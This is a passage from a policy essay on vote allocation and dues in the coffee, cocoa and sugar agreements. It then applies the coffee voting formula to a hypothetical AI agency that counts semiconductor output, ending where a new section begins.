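The 2007 coffee agreement treats the Union as one importer with one set of basic votes. No member may hold two-thirds or more of the votes in its class, so the maximum is 666 votes.

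The next table uses the import figures in the International Coffee Organization's vote table for 2025/26. The two columns of votes without a cap are calculated, and the second corrects the clerical error in the Union's imports described earlier.

| Importing member | Average imports (million bags) | Share of imports | Votes without a cap | Votes without a cap, corrected | Actual votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
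| European Union | 104.3 | 81.88% | 795 | 756 | 666 |
| Japan | 7.1 | 5.60% | 59 | 71 | 99 |
| Russia | 5.9 | 4.66% | 50 | 60 | 83 |
| United Kingdom | 5.0 | 3.95% | 43 | 52 | 71 |
| Switzerland | 3.8 | 2.95% | 33 | 40 | 54 |
| Norway | 0.7 | 0.57% | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Tunisia | 0.5 | 0.40% | 9 | 10 | 12 |

With the printed figures, the cap reduces the Union's votes by 129 and raises Japan's from 59 to 99. With the corrected figures, the Union loses 90 votes and Japan rises from 71 to 99.

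A year earlier, the International Coffee Organization's *Distribution of votes for the calculation of contributions for coffee year 2024/25* (2024) gave the Union's average as 80.1 million bags. Arithmetic rules out the possibility that the average apparently rose to 104.3 million because the staff had started counting trade between member states. Unless the organisation revises old figures, a four-year average changes only because one year replaces another. To raise the average by 24.2 million bags, the Union's imports in 2024 would have had to exceed those of 2020 by about 97 million, which is almost as much as all the exporting members ship in a year.

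The annual figures that the International Coffee Organization circulated in July 2025 put the Union's imports at 82.5 million bags in 2024 and at no more than 84.4 million in any of the four years. The true average was 81.2 million, a rise of 1.4 per cent. The rest of the reported rise comes from the clerical error. The wrong figure was already in the Organization's first version of the table, dated 22 September 2025, and remained there in March 2026. The Union was over the cap in both years, so its votes stayed at 666.

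### Trade inside the Union

The figure of about 80 million bags probably already includes trade between member states. Counting that trade is the most likely reason for the revision, described earlier, that raised the Union's recorded 2019 imports by about half. The 2007 agreement does not specify whether such trade counts. The 2022 agreement, as printed in the Council of the European Union's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2026), expressly includes the Union's imports from "within itself".

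If green coffee lands in Germany and a German company roasts it and sells it to Poland, the Union's imports therefore include the same coffee twice. No other importer's internal trade is counted, and neither is coffee that moves between Brazilian states. The argument for counting trade within the Union is that Germany and Poland would each report these imports if they were separate members. But the Union joins as one member because it has a common trade policy, so it is odd to measure its trade as though it were 27 countries.

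Internal trade currently has little effect on votes. If it is the same share of the Union's imports as the 2019 revision implies, excluding it would reduce the 2021–24 average to about 54 million bags. The Union would then get about 680 votes before the cap is applied, still above the limit of 666. A slightly larger reduction would bring it under the cap, leaving no surplus votes for the other importers to share.

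Dues are another matter. Under the 2022 agreement they depend on imports and exports together, so a bag sold from Germany to Poland counts once as an export and once as an import. The cap will still limit the Union's votes, but nothing will limit its dues in the same way. (This agreement was not yet in force when a working group was due to meet in July 2026 to prepare for it, according to the International Coffee Organization's *Facteurs de conversion de l'OIC* (2026).)

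### What 666 votes can do

Under the coffee council's 70 per cent rule, when every importer votes, a proposal needs 700 importer votes to pass, and 301 can block it. The Union has 666, so it can block any proposal alone but needs 34 more importer votes to pass one. Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom or Switzerland could each supply those votes. Norway and Tunisia together could not, because they have only 27.

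The four larger of the other importers have 307 votes together and can stop the Union if they all vote against it. If even one of them abstains, the Union can win without any support. For example, if Switzerland abstains and everyone else opposes the Union, importers cast 946 votes, and the Union's 666 are 70.4 per cent of them. The cap therefore makes the Union find a partner only when nearly all the other votes are cast against it.

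The Union can also keep the council from making decisions at a session by staying away, because a quorum requires members with two-thirds of the votes in each class. The other six importers have 334 votes, about half the number needed. If there is still no quorum after two postponements of at least two hours each, the council must defer its decisions to the next session.

The Union's power depends heavily on how the treaty counts it. The next table compares three methods, all using the corrected import figures. The first gives each of the 27 states its own basic votes and adds up the results, much as the cocoa organisation does. It assumes that no state reaches a cap.

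| Method | European Union | Other six importers | Can the Union pass a decision among importers alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 27 states' votes | 785 | 215 | Yes |
| One member without a cap | 756 | 244 | Yes |
| One member with the present cap | 666 | 334 | No, if every importer votes |

The Union has 29 fewer votes as a single member than its states would have as separate members, but the other importers would still be powerless without the cap. Capping each state's votes would not help those importers if the Union's states voted together.

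When another importer loses its votes, the Union gains none of them. The International Coffee Organization's *Redistribution of votes in the Council for coffee year 2025/26* (2026) removed Russia and Tunisia from the March 2026 session for not paying their dues. Japan rose to 139 votes, the United Kingdom to 100, Switzerland to 76 and Norway to 19, while the Union stayed at 666. The Union could still pass a proposal with the support of Japan, the United Kingdom or Switzerland.

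Britain's departure from the Union had the opposite effect. If the Union's total still included British imports, the Union would have the same 666 votes, but Japan would have about 127 instead of 99. Britain's 71 votes therefore came entirely from the other small importers.

The cap also saves the Union money as long as dues are based on votes. The same March 2026 document shows Britain owing £86,336 for its 71 votes, or £1,216 a vote. At that rate, the Union pays about £109,000 a year less than it would without a cap, and Japan pays about £34,000 more. In return, Japan gets 28 extra votes, which it can use to help the Union pass a proposal or to help the other importers block one.

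### Disagreement among the Union's members

Because the Union votes as a single member, opponents can no longer persuade one European state to vote differently from the others. In the 2021 cocoa list, the Netherlands accounted for 290 votes and France for 95. If each state had cast its own votes, these two could together have blocked a special vote. As members of the Union, they have to persuade the other member states before the council meets.

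Member governments normally decide the Union's position on trade matters by a qualified majority, which depends on the number of states in favour and their populations, not on how much cocoa they trade. The Netherlands accounted for almost a third of the Union's cocoa votes in 2021 but has only about 4 per cent of its people. Even together with France, it cannot block a qualified majority decision, because two states are too few and their combined population is too small. Dutch cocoa imports therefore add greatly to the Union's voting power but give the Dutch government no extra say in how the Union uses it.

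## Share-based votes after the end of market intervention, 1989 to 2026

The coffee council suspended quotas in July 1989 but kept the formula that had divided votes on them among its members. The cocoa council also kept its formula, although it no longer runs a buffer stock. Both organisations still calculate every member's votes each year, but those votes now decide much smaller matters than crop prices.

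### What is left to vote on

Without quotas or a buffer stock, the councils still decide budgets, appointments, suspensions, conversion factors and successor treaties, but they can commit governments to little else. The 2022 coffee agreement (UK Government printing) bars the organisation from borrowing and limits each member's liability to its dues, and the cocoa treaty has similar rules. The coffee organisation's budget for 2025/26 is about £2.4 million, a tiny fraction of the Tin Council's debts in 1985.

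Votes also have some procedural uses. Any two cocoa members with at least 200 votes each can call a special session. Ghana had 202 votes in 2021, but only 169 in the October 2025 table that UNCTAD printed with the newest cocoa treaty. Côte d'Ivoire and the European Union are now the only two members that can call a session this way. The loss hardly matters to Ghana, because any five members can also call one.

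Both treaties require their councils to seek consensus and to vote only if that fails. Formal votes seem to be rare, though neither organisation appears to publish a count. In February 2026 a coffee working group discussed the rules for a new board of affiliate members. These are companies and civil-society groups that will pay a fee and give advice but have no votes. According to the International Coffee Organization, the talks had reached an impasse. At the same meeting Brazil's delegate questioned whether the group had a mandate to revise the financial and staff rules, and the chair offered to consult the secretariat and, if necessary, refer the question to the council. The minutes record no vote on either matter, but this is weak evidence of what the council would do, because a working group only prepares decisions for it.

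The secretariat still prepares for a vote at every session. Before the council met in March 2026, it circulated provisional voting figures, which it was to recalculate at the opening once it knew which delegates had credentials and which held proxies. Members evidently want to know what the result of a vote would be, even if they expect to avoid one.

### The exporters' table for 2025/26

The next table combines the International Coffee Organization's two distributions of exporters' votes for 2025/26. One includes all 42 exporting members, and the other excludes the 14 whose membership the council has suspended for persistent arrears. The dues are calculated at £1,216 a vote, the rate implied by the bills the organization listed in March 2026.

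| Exporting member | Share of exports | Votes, all members | Votes without suspended members | Dues for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 40.53% | 325 | 358 | £435,328 |
| Colombia | 11.20% | 94 | 103 | £125,248 |
| Vietnam | 10.59% | 89 | 97 | £117,952 |
| Indonesia | 6.59% | 57 | 62 | £75,392 |
| India | 6.32% | 55 | 60 | £72,960 |
| Honduras | 4.86% | 43 | 47 | £57,152 |
| Ethiopia | 4.32% | 39 | 43 | £52,288 |
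| 21 other active members | 14.28% | 217 | 230 | £279,680 |
| 14 suspended members | 1.31% | 79 | 0 | – |

Brazil can block any decision alone under the 70 per cent rule of the 2007 agreement, which still governs the council. If all 42 exporters voted, the other 41 would have 673 of the 998 votes and would need 699. With 14 members suspended, the exporters other than Brazil that can still vote have 642 votes and need 700. A repeat vote cannot override a lone opponent.

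But Brazil cannot pass much by itself. Even with the support of Colombia, Vietnam, Indonesia and India, it would be 20 votes short of a majority among the active exporters. Those four countries have 322 votes between them and could also block a decision without Brazil, but no three of them could.

Brazil's veto is fairly secure. With all 42 members voting, Brazil would need about 37.5 per cent of exports to keep 301 votes. If the other exporters' sales stayed the same, Brazil's average could fall by about 12 per cent before Brazil lost the veto. With 14 members suspended, the average could fall by about a quarter.

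The wording of the 2022 agreement leaves a small doubt about vetoes. Article 2 defines a distributed majority as 70 per cent of the votes of the members present and voting in each class. But article 15 refers to 70 per cent "of exporting Members, present and voting", which could mean 70 per cent of the countries rather than of their votes. Brazil would then be one exporter among 28 and could not block a decision alone. The definition in article 2 should prevail, because otherwise the detailed rules for dividing votes would have almost no purpose.

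### Dues and arrears

Under the 2007 agreement, a member's dues depend on its votes, including its basic votes. An exporting member that sells no coffee abroad, such as Gabon, still has five votes and so pays £6,080 a year. Nepal pays the same amount on average exports of 1,177 bags, or more than £5 a bag, while Brazil pays about a penny a bag.

Negotiators created basic votes to give small traders more influence, but these votes also impose a fixed charge on the smallest exporters, and many do not pay it. The council has suspended 13 of the 23 exporters with only five or six votes, but only one of the 19 with more, Tanzania. Liberia exported an average of 163 bags a year and owes £78,840, or more than £480 for each bag it exported in an average year.

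When small exporters stop paying, most of their votes go to large ones. The 14 suspended members accounted for 1.3 per cent of exports but would have had 79 votes, nearly all of them basic votes. Brazil gained 33 votes from their suspension, Colombia nine, Vietnam eight and Burundi none.

The remaining exporters also take over the suspended members' dues. The suspensions raised Indonesia's votes from 57 to 62, and it was billed £1,216 for each, or £75,392 in total. By the same calculation, the suspensions added about £40,000 a year to Brazil's dues, though Brazil did not need the extra votes to keep its veto.

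Coffee members lose their votes after six months without paying, but the executive director may overlook a shortfall of up to £1,000 or 5 per cent of the bill, whichever is greater, if the member pays it the following year. After a longer period of arrears, the council can suspend membership, which also stops new dues from accumulating. The 2022 agreement sets this period at more than 21 months and lets a member return once the council approves a repayment plan.

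Dues for 2025/26 were payable on 1 October, so the six-month limit still allowed members that had not paid to vote at the session of 25 and 26 March. Britain, India and Indonesia each owed a full year's dues in early March but kept their votes. In all, members still owed £574,732 of that year's dues, more than a fifth of the budget.

The cocoa council has stricter deadlines. Two months into the financial year, the executive director asks members that have not paid in full to do so, and a member that still has not paid a month later loses its votes. But the treaty calculates dues as if no one had lost any votes. The other members therefore receive a defaulter's votes without having to pay its dues, unless the council later decides to stop charging the defaulter.

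Some governments leave instead. Uganda, which had the fifth-largest coffee quota in 1962, is now a former member with £38,109 unpaid.

### Votes by volume and value

The 2022 coffee agreement keeps the five basic votes but divides the rest in a new way. Half follow each member's share of its class's trade by volume, and half follow its share by value. With *n* members in the class, a volume share *v* and a value share *w*, a member holds

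5 + (1000 − 5*n*) × (*v* + *w*)/2

votes. An exporter gains if its coffee sells for more than the class average and loses if it sells for less.

Colombia and Vietnam export similar amounts, but Colombia grows arabica, which usually costs more than the robusta that Vietnam mainly grows. The next table uses their actual volumes and invented prices, with all 42 exporters voting.

| Exporter | Share by volume | Price compared with average (invented) | Share by value | Votes by volume alone | Votes by volume and value |
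|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 11.20% | 30% higher | 14.56% | 94 | 107 |
| Vietnam | 10.59% | 30% lower | 7.41% | 89 | 76 |

The gap between them grows from 5 votes to 31. If the two types of coffee sold for the same price, it would shrink back to 5. A general rise in coffee prices does not change any exporter's share that year, but it gives the year more weight in the four-year average. If prices double in the last of four years and volumes stay constant, that year accounts for 40 per cent of the value figures but 25 per cent of the volume figures. An exporter therefore loses more votes from a bad harvest in a year of high prices than from the same harvest in a year of low prices.

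High prices do little to increase the votes of very small exporters. Panama's 32,219 bags currently give it no proportional votes. To gain one, it would have to sell its coffee for just over three times the average price.

Brazil could in theory lose its veto. With all 42 members voting, it would fall below 301 votes if its coffee sold at a discount of more than about 15 per cent to the exporters' average price. With the 14 suspended, the discount would have to be about 32 per cent, which seems unlikely for a country that exports so much arabica.

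The new formula rewards countries that improve their coffee, which the quota system of the 1980s failed to do. But it requires statistics on value, which are easier to dispute than weights. An exporter and its foreign parent company can choose the price for sales between them, and exchange rates change between the contract and the shipment. Article 13 of the treaty does not specify a currency or a method of valuation.

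### Who will pay more for coffee membership

The 2022 agreement bases dues on total trade (imports plus exports) instead of votes, and again gives volume and value equal weight. Its minimum charge equals the current dues for five votes, so the smallest exporters would pay no less than they do now.

The table below gives rough estimates based on volume alone. It uses the corrected import figures for the European Union and assumes that member states trade about 27 million bags a year with each other, which count as both imports and exports. It leaves out exports by other importers and imports by exporters.

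| Member | Share of dues, 2025/26 | Estimated share under the 2022 rules |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 33.3% | 45% |
| Brazil | 17.9% | 17.7% |
| Colombia | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| Japan | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Kenya | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Gabon | 0.25% | 0.25% |

The Union would pay far more, although the cap would still limit its votes. Kenya and similar exporters would pay less because basic votes would no longer add to their bills. Brazil's share would hardly change. Adding the importers' other exports would lower it, but the value of Brazil's coffee could raise or lower it.

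Some exporters will nevertheless pay more. The secretariat plans to propose transitional arrangements for "certain exporting and developing Members" whose dues rise under the new system, but the February minutes give no amounts or dates. Dues will probably rise most for members whose coffee is expensive and for those that export little but import a lot, since an exporter's imports do not currently count towards its dues.

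Brazil's delegate told the same meeting that countries were not prepared for higher contributions, and wanted the organisation to cut spending and staff as the International Sugar Organization had done. Brazil also objected to the review of conversion factors.

The 2022 agreement had not taken effect by July 2026, so the 2007 agreement still governed votes and dues. In February the Union's delegate expected the Union to complete ratification by the end of the year, and thought the treaty might take effect late in 2026 or early in 2027. The start date depends partly on vote shares under the 2007 agreement. On the 2025/26 figures, the importers cannot reach the required two-thirds of their votes without the Union. The exporters could reach two-thirds of theirs without Brazil, but only if nearly all the others ratified, including those the council has suspended.

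### Which cocoa agreement took effect in October 2026

The International Cocoa Agreement, 2026, is a new treaty, separate from the 2010 agreement, whose amendments the cocoa council approved in September 2022. A United Nations conference adopted the new treaty in Geneva on 13 February 2026. It took definitive effect on 1 October 2026, after the council adopted a resolution in Abidjan on 15 September, as reported in Abidjan.net's *Cacao : l'Accord international de 2026 entre définitivement en vigueur le 1er octobre* (2026).

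The confusion is understandable because governments were still approving the older amendments in 2026. The European Parliament consented to them that year by 601 votes to 13, with 34 abstentions.

The new treaty had not met its ordinary conditions for entry into force, so the governments concerned used article 58(3), a fallback clause like the one that had started the 1980 cocoa agreement. The organisation's status table, ICCO (2026), listed four participants by June: Togo, Nicaragua, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. On 27 August, Madagascar became the fifth country to sign, according to Agence Afrique's *Madagascar signe l'Accord internationale sur le cacao 2026* (2026). All five are exporters, and together they account for about 48 per cent of world cocoa exports. The 2010 treaty had required 80 per cent of exports and 60 per cent of imports.

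The treaty entered into force definitively before all its members had ratified it. Côte d'Ivoire had been applying it provisionally since April. According to *Le Gouvernement ivoirien sollicite le feu vert du Parlement* (Levalois, 2026), its cabinet asked parliament to approve ratification only on 25 November, eight weeks after the treaty took effect.

The voting formula and the cap of 400 did not change. Votes do not depend on the value of a country's cocoa, so Madagascar, whose cocoa all counts as fine or flavour, gains none from its higher quality. Dues are still proportional to votes. On the October 2025 table, Côte d'Ivoire, with 400 votes, would therefore pay 20 per cent of the budget, although it accounts for 46 per cent of world exports. The Union, with 947 votes, would pay 47 per cent.

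The new treaty makes amendments easier to pass. An amendment must be accepted by half of the members in each class, holding half of that class's votes. The International Cocoa Organization's amended 2010 text required 75 per cent of the members and 85 per cent of the votes. On the October 2025 figures, Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana could each have blocked an amendment alone under the old rule, but neither could now. Among importers, the European Union now needs either Russia or Switzerland to join it in accepting an amendment, instead of both. A member that does not accept an amendment in time must leave the agreement, unless the council gives it longer.

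Côte d'Ivoire can still block an amendment at an earlier stage, because the council has to recommend it first. If the council can't reach consensus, a recommendation requires a special vote, which the amended 2010 text defines as two-thirds of the votes cast in each class. Côte d'Ivoire's 400 votes are enough to block a recommendation, but Ghana's 169 are not, so Ghana has lost its only veto.

The change of treaty also led a network of anti-corruption journalists to question, in November 2026, whether the organisation's executive director could lawfully stay in office under the new agreement, as reported in KOACI's *Côte d'Ivoire : Gouvernance du cacao mondial, l'ICCO fragilisée par une controverse* (2026). Article 66 keeps earlier decisions in effect unless their own terms ended them on the day the new treaty began. This appears to support the director staying, though the answer also depends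 on the terms of the appointment.

Only the council can appoint a successor. If it could not agree and had to vote, either Côte d'Ivoire or the Union could block a candidate. Members have tried to keep such choices from becoming a contest between exporters and importers. A declaration attached to the treaty calls for choosing mainly on merit and alternating the post between the two groups when candidates are equally good.

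### Sugar without separate classes

Under the International Sugar Agreement of 1992, exporters and importers share a single pool of 2,000 votes, and a member's dues depend on its votes, as in the cocoa agreement. A sugar exporter can therefore gain votes that an importer loses, which is impossible in the coffee and cocoa councils because exporters and importers there have separate pools.

It also means that neither side has a veto as a class. Suppose exporters had 1,100 votes and importers 900, and each side voted as a bloc. The exporters would win any decision that needed a simple majority of the pool, whereas in a council with distributed majorities the importers would block it. Importers would find it hard to accept being outvoted in this way if the council set export quotas. But the sugar organisation, like the coffee and cocoa bodies, now mainly collects statistics and publishes studies,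 so importers need the protection of a separate majority less.

### Why the formula survived

Dues explain much of why votes stayed tied to trade shares after market intervention ended. An organisation has to divide its costs among its members, and trade shares are a reasonable measure of who benefits. The coffee secretariat's vote table for 2025/26 was expressly "for the calculation of contributions", and the recent disputes over coffee statistics were about members' dues.

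A clause in the amended 2010 cocoa text supports this explanation. If the council recognises that an exporter has suffered a disaster beyond its control, it calculates the country's votes from actual exports in that year and the next three, instead of from the usual average. Since exports normally fall after a disaster, the country loses votes sooner. This lowers its dues, which the same article forbids the council from excusing directly, but it makes little sense as a way to protect the country's influence. When coffee votes helped to decide quotas, a country with a failed harvest would have wanted to keep its votes.

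But dues cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2022 coffee agreement separates them from votes and still has a detailed voting formula. Its negotiators could have given each exporter an equal vote and divided the budget by trade. Brazil would then have had one vote in 42 while paying more than a sixth of the budget, so it had good reason to refuse. Vetoes are also still useful when a council decides how much members pay or which conversion factors to use.

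Habit probably matters too, since each new treaty started from the text of the last one. Members also have little reason to fight over a formula they seldom use in a formal vote. The small exporters have the strongest complaint, because they pay the most for each bag they sell and their votes rarely affect the result. Most have stopped paying instead of trying to change the formula, and without a vote they will find it hard to change now.

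## What would count as a country's semiconductor output

The coffee formula attributes each bag of green coffee to the country that grew it. An AI agency that divided votes by chip output could not attribute chips so simply, because companies in several countries contribute to every AI chip, and each of their governments could claim it.

### How an AI chip is made

The first stage is design. American companies such as Nvidia design most AI chips and leave manufacturing to others. In 2025, American companies earned 92 per cent of the combined revenue of the ten largest chip designers without factories, and Nvidia alone earned 57 per cent, based on revenue figures in *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a survey of the chip industry.

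Factories then print the circuits on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold many chips. For the most advanced chips they need lithography machines that project the pattern with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these. Among the ten largest suppliers of chipmaking equipment, American companies earned 43.7 per cent of the revenue in the third quarter of 2025, Dutch companies 27.7 per cent and Japanese companies 24.1 per cent.

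Taiwan leads in fabrication. Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, is a foundry, which means it makes chips to other companies' designs. It took 72.3 per cent of world foundry revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

AI processors also need fast memory, which manufacturers build by stacking memory chips. South Korea is the largest producer of the common types of memory. The OECD's *The chip landscape* puts monthly factory capacity as of September 2025 at 4.58 million wafers for Korea, 2.37 million for China and 2.21 million for Japan. These figures don't separate out stacked memory.

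Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC packages many AI chips itself. Among companies that package and test chips for others, those based in Taiwan and China have over 70 per cent of the market, according to Zeng (2026) of the research firm IDC. Finally, manufacturers mount the packaged chips on boards and build these into servers. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this work at plants in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere.

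### One origin or several

A single chip may therefore combine a Californian design, a Taiwanese wafer, patterns from a Dutch machine and Korean memory, and leave a Mexican factory inside a server. Coffee crosses borders too, but Brazilian beans are still Brazilian after a German company roasts them. A chip's origin can't be traced to a raw material in the same way, because little of its value lies in the silicon. The Californian design may not cross a border as goods, in which case customs officers never record it.

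The choice of stage changes the result enormously.

| Measure | United States | Taiwan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the ten largest chip designers, 2025, by headquarters | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Value added in the whole chip industry, 2022 | 38% | 11% | 11% |
| Capacity for advanced logic chips, 2025, by factory location | 24% | 45% | 11% |
| Foundry capacity for all chips, 2023, by factory location | 6% | 46% | 26% |

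The second row is a Boston Consulting Group estimate that credits design to the country where a company has its headquarters and fabrication to the country where the factory is. An American company's designs therefore count as American, while fabrication at its factory in Ireland counts as Irish. The third row divides each country's capacity by about 3.46 million wafers a month, the total implied by the OECD's count of 48 advanced factories averaging 72,000 wafers a month each. The last row comes from Evertiq's *Taiwan’s foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%*, which reports estimates by the research firm TrendForce.

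Even for the whole industry, the American share depends on the measure. Companies with American headquarters made 53.4 per cent of the world's chip sales in 2025, according to LaRocca's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (2026). But Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Devices Industry 2026* (2026) puts the American share of value added at 37 per cent. Nvidia's sales, for example, include what it pays TSMC for wafers, which value added excludes.

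### Wafers, chips, sales or computing power

Wafers are the easiest unit to count. They come in different sizes, but analysts can convert them by area. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, and the OECD gives its figures in 8-inch equivalents. However, a wafer of simple chips counts as much as a wafer of AI processors. China can make 6.28 million wafers a month of power chips, which control electric current in products such as cars and chargers. That is four times Taiwan's capacity for advanced logic. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 77 per cent of its wafer revenue from its 7-nanometre and more advanced processes (TSMC 2026), so buyers do not value all wafers equally.

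Counting chips would be a worse measure, because an AI processor would count the same as any other chip. LaRocca, who works for the American semiconductor industry's trade association, writes that one AI server rack contains more than 4,500 packaged chips. Most of them are not AI processors.

Sales value reflects the difference between a cheap chip and an expensive one, but analysts disagree about what to include. *Taiwan at the Core* gives two figures for Nvidia's 2025 revenue, $125.7 billion from the research firm Gartner and $205.7 billion from TrendForce. Gartner counted semiconductor revenue, and TrendForce probably included more of what Nvidia sells. The $80 billion gap is about a tenth of the world chip market by Gartner's measure. If sales determined votes, a country could gain dozens of votes from a change of definition. It could also gain votes without making more chips if a shortage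 raised their price.

Computing power is the measure closest to what an AI agency would care about. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, measures it in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. This is a conversion factor like the 2.6 for soluble coffee, but it is based on specifications, and chips often perform differently in practice. It also applies only to processors, so it leaves out ASML's machines and Korean memory, which have no computing power of their own, although an AI chip needs both.

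### The coffee formula applied to advanced fabrication

Figures for the fabrication of advanced logic chips are unusually clear. Logic chips process data, and the OECD calls them advanced if the factory uses a process below 20 nanometres. Nearly all of the 48 factories able to produce these chips make nothing else, so there is little doubt about what their wafers contain. The category is still too broad for an AI agency, because AI processors are mostly made using processes below 6 nanometres.

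Suppose the producing class has six members: Taiwan, the United States, China and three others that share the remaining capacity. Each gets five basic votes, the other 970 votes are divided in proportion to capacity, and no member can hold more than 400 votes, as in the 1983 coffee agreement.

| Member | Wafers a month (million) | Share | Votes without a cap | Votes with a cap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
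| Taiwan | 1.55 | 44.8% | 440 | 400 |
| United States | 0.84 | 24.3% | 241 | 258 |
| China | 0.39 | 11.3% | 114 | 123 |
| Three others together | 0.68 | 19.6% | 205 | 219 |

Taiwan can block any two-thirds decision alone, with or without the cap, but the cap makes it harder for Taiwan to pass one. Taiwan and the United States together have 681 votes without the cap, enough for two-thirds. The cap reduces their total to 658, nine too few, so they need a third member. The United States and China could also block a two-thirds decision together.

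In this example, the Netherlands would get votes for fabrication only if it was one of the three others, and it has no advanced logic factory. Yet no factory can make chips at 5 nanometres or below without machines from the Dutch company ASML. Coffee had no comparable problem, because no single country supplied something that every grower needed.

The example also assumes that Taiwan could join, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China would probably object. If the other five members formed the class without Taiwan, the United States would have about 435 votes before the cap and a veto once the cap was applied.

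### The factory's country or the owner's

More than 90 per cent of TSMC's capacity is in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, so for Taiwan it makes little difference today whether output is credited to the factory's country or its owner's. The choice will matter more as TSMC builds abroad. Focus Taiwan reports that the company plans to start commercial production of 3-nanometre chips at a second Arizona plant in the second half of 2027 and at a second plant in Kumamoto, Japan, in 2028. TrendForce's *TSMC Boosts Arizona Investment by US$100B, Plans 4 More Fabs* (2026) puts TSMC's total planned investment in Arizona at $265 billion.

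Crediting the owner's country would move output from the United States to Taiwan. Van Gerven reports in *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* that TrendForce expected American capacity for advanced chips to rise from 12 to 17 per cent of the world total by 2027, with Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung accounting for over half of it.

The next table continues the example. The OECD expects the United States to add 0.62 million wafers a month of advanced capacity, Taiwan 0.47 million and four other economies 0.52 million. The last column uses an invented figure of 0.4 million for the part of the American total that TSMC will own, and credits that part to Taiwan.

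| Member | Present capacity, by location | With planned factories, by location | With planned factories, by TSMC's ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 400 | 392 | 400 |
| United States | 258 | 285 | 235 |
| China and three others | 342 | 324 | 365 |

(The middle column adds up to 1,001 because of rounding.) The United States loses about 49 votes under the owner rule, which gives Taiwan credit for the Arizona plants. Taiwan gains only eight votes before it reaches the cap, and the remaining 41 go to China and the other three members.

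The counting rule also changes which countries can win a vote. With the planned factories included, Taiwan and the United States together could pass a two-thirds decision if votes were allocated by factory location, but the other four could block them if votes were allocated by ownership.

A full owner rule would give some of this back to the United States, because Intel, an American company, has advanced factories in Ireland and Israel, which would lose nearly all their claim. Foreign companies have also built most of the capacity in Singapore and Malaysia, though mainly for other kinds of chip.

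Counting output by the factory's location seems better for an agency that has to enforce rules, since the government there can inspect the plant or shut it down. A factory's location is also easier to establish than a company's nationality. The OECD gives the example of STMicroelectronics, a chipmaker incorporated in the Netherlands, with headquarters in Switzerland and factories in Singapore, France and Italy. Most commercial databases list it as Swiss or Italian. But a location rule would let companies move votes between countries when they choose where to build, and it would give governments another reason to subsidise factories.

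### How good are the figures?

Ordinary trade statistics cannot show how many AI chips a country makes. The international customs classification puts AI processors in the same six-digit category as cheap microcontrollers, and it classifies many boards and servers containing them as computers or computer parts. Production statistics are no more detailed. *Global share of value added for semiconductor manufacturing* (2026), from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, uses an industry category that combines chips with other electronic components and circuit boards.

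Re-exports also lead to double counting. If Taiwan ships $100 million of chips to a distributor in Singapore, which sends them on to Malaysia for assembly into servers, total exports include the chips twice, and a third time if Malaysia exports the servers. The council could subtract imports from exports, as the cocoa organisation does for beans, but this works only if goods are imported and exported under the same category. It would not cancel out a chip that is imported as a processor and exported as part of a computer.

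Smuggling would distort chip figures differently from those for coffee or tin. Unrecorded tin never entered the producer's figures, whereas a smuggled AI chip has usually left its factory legally, so it is already counted in the producing country's output and only its destination is wrong. This matters little if votes are based on production but a great deal if they are based on imports or installed chips. Epoch AI estimates Chinese purchases of Nvidia chips from reported sales and does not explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China.

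Factory data are more promising, but companies are reluctant to share them. One of the OECD's main sources is a quarterly list of factories from SEMI, an industry association. The OECD publishes capacity only by country because industry and commercial data providers would not otherwise cooperate. Country totals conceal a company's capacity only if it has domestic rivals. Since TSMC dominates advanced fabrication in Taiwan, publishing Taiwan's total comes close to publishing TSMC's.

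The OECD also measures capacity, meaning what factories could produce. Votes based on capacity would give a government credit for idle factories, whereas unharvested coffee never counted toward a country's votes. The OECD warns that its data on chip types are probably incomplete.

Governments already argue about the shares. In July 2026 President Trump said that TSMC would double its Arizona project and that the American share of chips would reach 50 per cent. According to TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026), Taiwan's economy minister replied that TSMC had 16 plants under construction or planned in Taiwan, including advanced packaging plants, and that the United States could never build as many.

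Published forecasts leave plenty of room for this dispute.

| Forecast | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, advanced capacity in 2030 | 28% | 55% |
| Taiwan's economy ministry, production below 5 nanometres in 2030 | 15% | 85% |
| TSMC, its own capacity at 2 nanometres and below, once the Arizona site is complete | 30% | – |

The first row is from SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025), the second from TrendForce (2026) and the third from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. The rows measure different things. The ministry's two figures add up to 100 per cent, which would give South Korea no share, so they may cover only TSMC. A treaty that referred only to "advanced chips" would let each government pick the definition that suited it.

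Independent estimates can check such claims, but only roughly. Epoch AI draws on company accounts, analysts and news reports because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales. Most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Suppose a member in a class of six has a central estimate of 10 per cent of world output, which would give it 102 votes. If the other members' estimates were right, it should have 72 votes if its true output were at the bottom of the range and 144 if it were at the top. By comparison, the correction to Papua New Guinea's coffee exports was worth less than half a vote.

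Epoch's estimates are also for companies that design chips, such as Nvidia and Huawei, so an agency would still have to work out where the chips were made.

### Four years is a long time for chips

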